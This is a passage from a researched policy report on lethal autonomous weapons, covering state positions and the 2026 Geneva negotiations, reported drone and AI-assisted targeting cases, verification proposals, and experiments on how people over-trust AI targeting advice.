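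China's definition is narrower still. Its 2018 paper for the CCW defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human intervention for its whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Since a weapon must meet all five criteria, a drone with an off switch would not count. China said that year that it supported a ban on using such weapons, but under this definition the ban would have covered almost no weapons that an army would want. In 2022 China used a similar list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and suggested regulating the others.

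Russia wants to regulate these weapons through existing law. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that human control was important but that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought the weapons could have large humanitarian advantages. Under this approach, therefore, only weapons or attacks that are already illegal would be forbidden, and each government would judge its own compliance.

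Israel's stance has a similar effect. Its diplomats have argued that human judgment enters throughout a weapon's life, including when engineers design and program it. On that view, a weapon that chose every target by itself would still reflect human judgment.

Ukraine's domestic rules are much stricter on paper. They prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target, which would rule out a drone that searches for its own targets, whether people or radars. But these are wartime rules for Ukraine's own forces, and its government can change them unilaterally.

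The states that want a treaty mostly favour a "two-tier" approach, which prohibits some weapons and regulates the rest. They do not all agree on which weapons to prohibit. In September 2025, 42 of them said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), although the draft did not ban weapons that target people.

| Position | Gun that shoots down missiles | Drone that searches for radars | Drone that searches for people |
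|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross proposal | Allowed, with limits | Allowed, with limits | Forbidden |
| Ukraine's domestic rules | Person must verify | Person must verify | Person must verify |
| States that want a treaty | Allowed, with limits | Allowed, with limits | No common position |
| United Kingdom, 2021 wording | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if people are involved enough |
| China, 2018 definition | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if someone can stop it |
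| Russia and Israel | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if it can obey existing law |

The last column is the most relevant to the risk of a deliberate massacre. Only the Red Cross proposal would forbid the weapon outright, and only Ukraine's rules would require a person to check each target. The other official positions depend on the user's willingness to obey the law, which someone planning a massacre has already decided to break.

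### The expert group's text

The expert group met for 30 days over three years to draft what it called "elements of an instrument". The first element is a definition of autonomous weapons broad enough to include the Harpy. Britain and China joined the consensus on it, so neither can easily return to its old definition in Geneva. But the chair called it a "working characterization", and the group left room to change it.

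The human-control clauses are easiest to follow in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025. It prohibited using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also described context-appropriate human judgement and control as "needed" for compliance with international law, and listed five measures by which states "should" ensure them:

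- Weapons operate under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the time and the number of engagements.
- The weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including through learning during the mission.
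- People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays within a set perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The limit on the number of engagements is the most relevant to mass killing. A commander who restricted a thousand drones to 20 attacks in total would cap the damage from a shared software fault at 20 wrongful strikes, provided that the limit worked. But the clause gives no number, so a commander could also set the limit at a thousand.

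The "and/or" in the deactivation clause is a significant concession to armies that expect jamming. Like the Pentagon's directive, the clause allows a drone that nobody can recall, as long as it stops by itself. Because the measures use "should", a state could ignore them and still argue that it had enough control. The November 2024 draft had made the absence of control a ground for prohibition.

Under the draft, states and individuals would also remain responsible for their decisions because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher in The Hague, thinks this leaves a gap in enforcement when human control is absent, according to the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026). A prosecutor may be unable to prove that an officer committed a crime if the officer neither chose a victim nor expected the strike.

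Russell had given the Lords a partial answer when they asked him about a drone strike on a wedding in Afghanistan that led to no prosecutions. He presumed that the commander had made a mistake in good faith. Someone who launched a weapon known to be incapable of telling civilians from fighters would be in a different legal position, because they would be deliberately using an indiscriminate weapon. That reasoning makes test results important evidence, but it also gives armies an incentive not to look too hard for faults.

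### What changed in September 2026

The chair circulated a new version on 3 September, two days before the talks ended. He had removed a paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that can't comply with the law. In the United Nations' transcript of the session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

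The loss of that paragraph is serious if, as Russell argues, mass production is the main danger. Rules that govern only how armies use the weapons would do little about a warehouse full of drones that a government might later sell or lose.

The group officially stopped the clock on 4 September and adopted its report in the early hours of the 5th. The adopted text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But it omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and weapon design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). It also covers only the law of armed conflict, whereas earlier wording covered all international law. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, but considered the text a sufficient basis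 for treaty negotiations.

The Washington Post reconstructed the last day from documents and accounts from three people with knowledge of the talks. Its report, summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), adds that the two countries forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The closest clause in the December draft called for a human to assess legal obligations regarding how the weapon identifies and selects targets.

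China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reported to have weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons") (谭, 2026) that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, nearly twice the number of diplomats other delegations had there. Small delegations struggled to keep up with the changes, according to the report. Xinhua has an obvious interest in publishing a story that embarrasses Washington, but it attributes the account to the Post, and Austria also complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

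According to the same report, several of the deleted provisions resemble parts of the Pentagon's own 2023 directive. American officials may have wanted to remain free to waive or rewrite that policy, so the deletions aren't necessarily hypocritical.

Governments interpret even the surviving clauses differently. On the final day Türkiye said, according to a United Nations transcript, that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and don't require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also thinks a weapon may act autonomously within mission limits that a person authorised beforehand. Under that interpretation, a commander could approve a search area and then let drones choose whom to attack within it.

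### The review conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By September, 70 of the CCW's 128 member states (about 55%) had backed negotiations. By the middle of the conference the campaigners counted 98 supportive states, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), though some of these were only open to the idea.

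Any one country can block a proposal in the CCW. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates continued the talks informally to get around its veto, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR.

The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. An earlier American effort of this kind was a political declaration on responsible military AI, issued in February 2023. Russell told the Lords that, apart from its provision on nuclear weapons, nearly all its requirements "apply equally well to the manufacture and sale of sandwiches". Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany favoured an "international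 instrument" over a binding protocol.

The wording weakened through the last night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty gave up a "protocol", first for an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol" and then for one with binding and non-binding "elements". At about two in the morning, the text on the screen still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

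Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his account favours one side, but the outcome he describes matches the news agencies' reports. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument by consensus, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. According to Politico, the decision that set this plan doesn't mention a legally binding instrument.

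The verb in the Geneva mandate matters less than the kind of agreement it names. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a proposal sponsored by Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. The Geneva mandate names only an instrument, which could turn out to be a list of good practices.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others would view it less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that treaty supporters had softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing.

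Even if the CCW adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2028, it would take time to have any effect. A CCW protocol enters into force six months after 20 states accept it, and it binds only the states that accept it. The protocol on blinding laser weapons was adopted in October 1995 and entered into force in July 1998. At that pace, a protocol on autonomous weapons would enter into force in August 2031.

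Løvold thinks states serious about the problem will now have to negotiate outside the CCW. Governments did this for the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after CCW talks stalled. A separate treaty could ban weapons that target people, because Russia and the United States would have no veto. But they would be unlikely to join, as they stayed out of the other two. The treaty could still discourage manufacturers and make the weapons harder to buy, which matters for armed groups that can't build their own. It would do much less to restrain the armies with the largest fleets.

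### What Washington and Beijing said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same month. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further. He said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

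An unwritten promise can still be useful if both leaders mean it, but this one is vague even as Bessent reported it, because a person who switches on a swarm is "involved" in its attacks. The commitment that President Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 was much more specific. It said that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing. Neither commitment would stop an army from sending out conventionally armed drones that choose their own targets.

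### How anyone could check

If governments agreed on a ban, an inspector could count the drones in a warehouse but couldn't tell from the outside whether their software waited for a pilot's order or chose its own targets. The owner could also show the inspector lawful software and install the banned version the next day.

Outsiders can't settle disputes about the autonomy of even a well-known weapon. Russell told the Lords that the Turkish maker of the Kargu drone had advertised it as able to hit human targets autonomously. When he raised this in Geneva in 2023, Türkiye's ambassador accused the international community of slander and denied that the drone had ever been autonomous. Russell had kept a copy of the original advertisement, but it doesn't prove that the software could do what the company claimed.

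Russell accepts that no treaty could stop the software from spreading, so he would concentrate on the hardware. He proposed that a treaty should also cover drones meant for human pilots, and require their onboard computers to be physically separate from the circuits that fire the weapon, so that changing the software would not be enough to make the drone autonomous. This could work well for drones that drop grenades or launch missiles, but less well for one-way attack drones, because steering such a drone into someone is itself the attack. The requirement could also rule out software that finishes an attack on a target the pilot has already chosen, which armies that face jamming would be very reluctant to give up.

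His second proposal is to compare the number of piloted drones with the number of piloting stations. If a country had 100,000 supposedly piloted drones but stations for only 50 pilots, inspectors would have reason to ask questions. But pilots use up cheap drones quickly. A pilot who flew ten a day for 300 days would need 3,000 a year, so 2,000 stations could account for six million drones, roughly what Ukraine is expected to build in 2026. The comparison would be more revealing for reusable drones, or for a country at peace with a huge stockpile and hardly any pilots in training.

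Russell also thinks monitoring factories could prevent civilian drone parts from being diverted into the mass production of weapons. His model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires companies to declare certain chemicals that have civilian uses and to let inspectors into their plants. Inspectors would have a harder job with drones than with chemicals, because the same kinds of factory now make millions of lawful drones.

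Inspectors could also check how a state has used its weapons. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep a sealed electronic record of each attack, including the order and who gave it. The army would deposit a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that does not reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them. If investigators later suspected that a machine had chosen the target, they could ask to see the record and compare it with the fingerprint.

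States that value secrecy may refuse even that. In its September statement, Türkiye insisted that the expert group's report should not require countries to share source code or training data, which inspectors would need to examine the software directly. Fingerprints avoid part of this problem because an army would open its records only after a suspicious attack.

Some arms treaties have worked without inspectors. The CCW protocol on blinding lasers has none, and no army is known to have made such weapons a regular part of its arsenal. But armies had little need for those lasers, while many believe they will need autonomous drones. Sealed records would have the most influence on a government that expects to justify its attacks afterwards, but a government that had decided on a massacre could stop keeping them.

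## What recent wars show about autonomy and large-scale killing

By early December 2026 there was no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon killing hundreds of people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argued for a treaty in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, and so had good reason to cite the worst cases available. The article names two fatal incidents, which together killed at least five people. Far more people died in Gaza, Sudan and Iran in attacks that humans formally decided to make.

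### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In spring 2020, forces allied with Libya's Turkish-backed government drove back the army of Khalifa Haftar, which had besieged Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Many news outlets took this to be the first time an autonomous weapon had killed people.

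The panel did not establish that. Its use of the word "or" leaves unclear whether a Kargu-2 or a piloted drone hit any particular convoy. Even a drone that needs no data link may not have chosen its own target, since an operator may have marked a truck before the link went down. The panel does mention "significant casualties", but in context the phrase seems to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. A Verge article reprinted in an ICRC casebook applied the phrase to his troops, though it also noted that the panel never said outright that the drones killed anyone. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) made the same observation.

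The Kargu's maker, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). The denial is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier advertising, of which Russell kept a copy. The panel doesn't describe what the people who launched the drones ordered them to do. There is therefore good evidence that a weapon advertised as autonomous reached the war in Libya despite an embargo, but the evidence that one killed anybody autonomously is poor.

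### Automatic final approach in Ukraine

Most of the "AI drones" in the Russia-Ukraine war are semi-autonomous. Their pilots choose the target, and software steers only the final approach. According to Trench Art, this guidance spread widely on short-range drones in 2025 and on mid-range ones in 2026. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry describes a similar switch from manual to automatic control for the last part of long-range flights.

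There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of all drones that have such software, but a partial one is available for the Hornet, an American-developed drone with a range of over 200 km. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months. At that rate, it would use about 40,000 a year. *Drones now account for over 80% of all strikes on enemy targets* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Ukraine counted nearly 820,000 drone strikes in 2025, so Hornets would equal roughly 5% of that total. The comparison is crude, because the Hornet figure counts launches while the strike figure counts targets hit, and many smaller drones carry similar software.

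Figures on success are scarce too. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that automatic guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. That estimate is a poor guide to how well fully autonomous weapons would work, because they must also find targets unaided, which is much harder than following a truck that a pilot has already marked.

Outside observers also cannot easily tell how much the Hornet does on its own. Rozouvan says its software can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, whereas RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, says that such drones home in "semi-autonomously". Both descriptions would fit a drone that can pick targets itself but is usually given them by its crew. RSIS cites 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles by mid-range drones in May 2026, which suggests that these drones are used mainly against military traffic rather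 than crowds.

### Two reports of drones choosing for themselves

The first report concerns a Ukrainian test in mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten small drones reportedly flew to an area people had selected, cut their radio links, searched for targets and attacked. They killed at least two Russian soldiers. Nobody approved the individual targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

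If the account is right, this was full autonomy by any definition, used against people. But the account rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, since it officially says it does not field such weapons. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and spoke at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy, so he had a commercial reason to make the technology sound effective, but the admission was awkward for his own government.

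The evidence for the second case is better. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team. Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and then pick its exact target by itself, most likely a propane tank.

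Investigators found cheap Nvidia computers in the wreckage of drones used in Zaporizhzhia, but no antennas through which a pilot could have steered them. The computer in the drone that killed the three civilians was not encrypted, so investigators could examine its stored terrain images and the code that listed its types of target. Nvidia confirmed that The New York Times had photographed its product, and said that resellers sell the computer in Russia but Nvidia does not. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, says that the fatal drone was not one of the two wrecks shown to reporters, and it includes no Russian response. The physical evidence about this type of drone is therefore strong, but outsiders have to trust Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia, about the fatal one.

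According to Kramer, the operators chose a particular petrol station, whereas Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they "selected a target category, not a victim". If the station counts as the target, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The deaths also seem to have resulted from a navigation error, since the drone failed to clear a building on its way. This was a small-scale example of the kind of accident that worries Scharre, but people had already decided to attack a civilian site in a city. Better software might have saved these three people, but the drone could still have blown up a propane tank near someone else.

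*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these three deaths were the first Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, and Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests.

### Drone attacks on civilians in Sudan

Single drone attacks have killed dozens of civilians in Sudan, where the army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In September 2025 a drone struck a mosque in the besieged city of El Fasher during dawn prayers and killed at least 70 people. That December, drones hit a kindergarten and then a hospital in the town of Kalogi. The World Health Organization counted 114 dead, 63 of them children. Sudanese officials blamed the RSF for both attacks. The RSF acknowledged neither and has generally denied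 targeting civilians. The army's drones have also killed civilians.

There seems to be no public evidence that the drones in these attacks chose their own targets. The army has large reusable drones made in Turkey, and the RSF has similar ones made in China. Remote crews normally fly and aim them. Both sides have also reportedly used one-way drones that fly to coordinates set before launch. Neither kind needs software that can recognise a victim. At Kalogi, further strikes reportedly hit people who were helping the wounded, which is easier to explain if somebody was watching and choosing targets. But nobody has published control records or an analysis of the drones' software, so some automation remains possible.

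The war in Sudan is evidence that an armed group can kill a hundred people with a few piloted drones if it has a foreign supplier and its victims have no air defence. A larger massacre required even less technology. When the RSF captured El Fasher in October 2025, gunmen reportedly killed more than 460 patients and companions at one hospital, according to the World Health Organization.

### Lavender in Gaza

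Lavender, a decision-support system used by the Israeli army, proposes people as targets but does not attack them. The Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call revealed it in April 2024, using interviews with anonymous intelligence officers. According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and a high score could put someone on a list for assassination. The magazines reported that the list reached as many as 37,000 people early in the war.

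An officer still had to approve each target before a crew bombed it. But Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), which excerpts the investigation, quotes a source who said that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp". They reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to check that the target was male. According to the sources, intelligence officers knew that the system was only about 90% accurate. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify these accounts.

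If nine in ten of the 37,000 people on the list were militants, about 3,700 were not. At the reported 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the entire list in about 206 hours of work. Checking each person for an hour would take 37,000 hours, 180 times as long.

The sources also said that in the early weeks the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If they were right, strikes within this limit could have killed more innocent people than Lavender's mistakes did. A strike on a correctly identified militant at home could still kill his family and neighbours, so even a perfect list would not have prevented those deaths.

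The Israeli army (IDF) rejects most of this. It says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. UPI (2024) reported that an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended the use of the software a few days after the story appeared.

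These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The army describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what people did under pressure, and the army's statement doesn't give the usual length of a check. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts. The army and the officers still disagree about whether Lavender used AI to judge who was a militant, and only access to the system could settle that. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* makes the same point about the reported claims in general, but concludes from the available evidence that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) examined four of the army's digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

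Nobody has established how many people died because Lavender listed them. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 33,000 deaths in the war when the story appeared, but that total includes fighters and people killed in attacks that did not involve the software.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Many reports called it a girls' school, though boys were among the dead. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, recorded at least 157 deaths and named victims where it could. A UN fact-finding mission reached the same total and counted 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

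The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. According to Just Security, fragments from the site were consistent with the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in this war, and video showed one hitting the naval base next door. A preliminary American inquiry reportedly blamed an outdated intelligence record that still labelled the school as part of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. People set a Tomahawk's target, so these strikes did not involve a fully autonomous weapon.

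The role of AI is less certain. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon had relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in Iran. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting, in which sources said that Maven took in the outdated label and included the school among the sites it recommended attacking. The sources also said that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the strike.

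Other sources blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with only old information had little reason to look for them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the note was missed because computer systems did not share information. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources said that the targeting platform itself had alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". If so, the software both recommended the school as a target and warned that the intelligence behind it was old.

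An outdated label could also have misled officers working from a paper list. The software matters more for its effect on the pace of strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Air Force Times, or about one every 86 seconds, and Maven reportedly cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Planners may have checked many of the targets long before the war, so the 86-second average does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing the school. Still, a force that attacks 1,000 sites in a day has many more old records to recheck than one that attacks 50.

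The United States has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame. As of October, the Pentagon had still not published its findings. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that month that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment. Central Command has tightened its targeting checks and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The added use of AI could help if the software compares new images with old labels and officers act on its warnings.

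### Whether targeting software has spared civilians

Minab and Gaza are also relevant to the American argument that this technology protects civilians, but two terrible cases can't settle it, because strikes that software made safer attract no attention. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, looked more broadly at early American use of Maven in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced the harm. Maven may not have caused the rise, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, and the number of strikes went up. But Russell had expected an increase in strikes to cancel out any gain in accuracy.

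### Why the lack of a massacre proves little

| Attack | Who or what chose the target | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Software, within an area people chose | At least 2 |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | People chose the petrol station, software the object to hit | 3 |
| Kalogi, 2025 | Apparently people | 114 |
| Minab, 2026 | People, reportedly on software's recommendation | At least 157 |

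In these four attacks, the death toll was higher where people chose the target. This doesn't show that autonomy makes weapons safer, because the two autonomous attacks were small trials with light drones, while a Tomahawk carries a warhead of about 450 kg. Ten quadcopters that each kill one or two people can kill at most 20, however badly their software fails.

Even a long record of large attacks without a disaster would not rule out a serious risk. Suppose armies had made 100 fully autonomous attacks, each big enough to kill hundreds of people if it went wrong, and none had gone wrong. If the true risk were 3% per attack, there would still be about a 5% chance of such a clean record (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). At that risk, a disaster would become more likely than not within another 23 attacks. The real number of attacks on that scale appears to be zero, so nobody can use the record to show that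 the risk is tiny or that it is serious.

Supervised defensive weapons such as Phalanx and Patriot have been in use for several decades, and their known accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, have killed few people. This record is evidence about guns and missiles that sit beside their crews and fire mostly at incoming objects, but it is much weaker evidence about thousands of drones searching a city.

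Outsiders might also fail to recognise an autonomous attack. Small Wars Journal points out that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, and the Chasiv Yar test took about two years to become public. Hundreds of deaths would be much harder to hide, but investigators might never learn whether a person or a machine had selected the victims.

Another reason nobody has carried out a deliberate massacre with autonomous weapons is that governments and armed groups that wanted to kill large numbers of people already had bombs, rifles and men willing to use them. Recent wars have not tested Russell's prediction about what small groups could do if someone mass-produced autonomous weapons, because nobody appears to have sold them in the necessary numbers.

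Lavender is evidence of what happens when software removes a shortage of targets. Before such systems, an army that wanted to bomb thousands of suspected militants needed analysts to identify them. If the officers' account is right, software supplied the names, and people checked each one more briefly to keep up. The pilots and officers who could have refused were still involved, and the bombing went ahead. This is relevant to autonomous weapons because they could also remove the shortage of people to carry out attacks.

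The added danger of letting a weapon attack without human approval depends partly on which account of Gaza is correct. If officers spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male, removing their approval would eliminate very little checking. If analysts examined every case independently, as the IDF says, it would eliminate a substantial protection.

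## Which kinds of human control would prevent which kinds of mass killing

A rule that a person must approve every strike could prevent many wrongful deaths if officers carefully check the strikes that software proposes. It would offer little protection if they approve them without checking. The accounts of Lavender conflict, so they don't establish which is more likely, but several researchers have tested how people behave when a machine advises them on whom to attack.

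### Whether approval amounts to control

In a 2004 paper on time-critical decisions, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued that people tend to stop looking for contrary information once a computer has offered a solution. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, she added that no algorithm can allow for everything that might happen, so some of its advice will be wrong. She also warned that a screen can become a moral buffer, because operators may feel that the computer made the decision. Accidents are more likely when operators don't check the computer's advice. The moral buffer matters more for deliberate massacres, since people who don't feel responsible for a killing have less reason to refuse.

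Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, judging by its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

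Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. AI advice had the most influence on people who knew a little about AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

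Many participants had good reason to doubt themselves and take advice, because in practice rounds without a time limit they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than chance. The finding about beginners is more worrying for armies, because a short course on AI might make officers trust it too much.

The best recent evidence on future officers is more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which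 the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group, according to the study's statistical model.

Training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. The statistical model adjusts for this, but not for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became familiar to almost everyone. Horowitz oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive and Samotin works at West Point, so they have some stake in the answer, though they reported a result that contradicted one of their predictions.

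Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, about as often as the public did. The figure probably exaggerates their distrust. It is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and had nothing to change.

People did far worse in a test that gave them little to check. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online to act as drone operators. Participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to recall the symbol on one of them. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they decided whether to fire a missile.

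When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

Holbrook's participants were not soldiers, and their task was not meant to resemble real military targeting. Still, comparing them with the West Point cadets suggests that approval works much better when the approver has independent evidence. The cadets had a picture and a guide, while Holbrook's participants had a fading memory. An officer watching live video of a truck is more like the cadets, while one who receives only a name, an address and a score from a computer is more like Holbrook's participants, who deferred to a robot giving random advice.

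Approving real targets could be harder than the task in either experiment. Participants gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, whereas an officer using targeting software usually sees the proposal first. The machine's advice was also wrong about half the time, and a system that inaccurate would not be deployed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with erratic ones. An officer who has seen 99 good proposals has little reason to suspect the hundredth. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation. A similar method reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but that result may not apply to choosing targets.

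Another result from West Point suggests that certification and human approval of strikes could fail together. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, although in the experiment the claimed testing had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Trusting a well-tested system more is usually sensible, but if reviewers miss a fault and certify a weapon, the certificate could make the officers who approve its strikes less likely to catch it.

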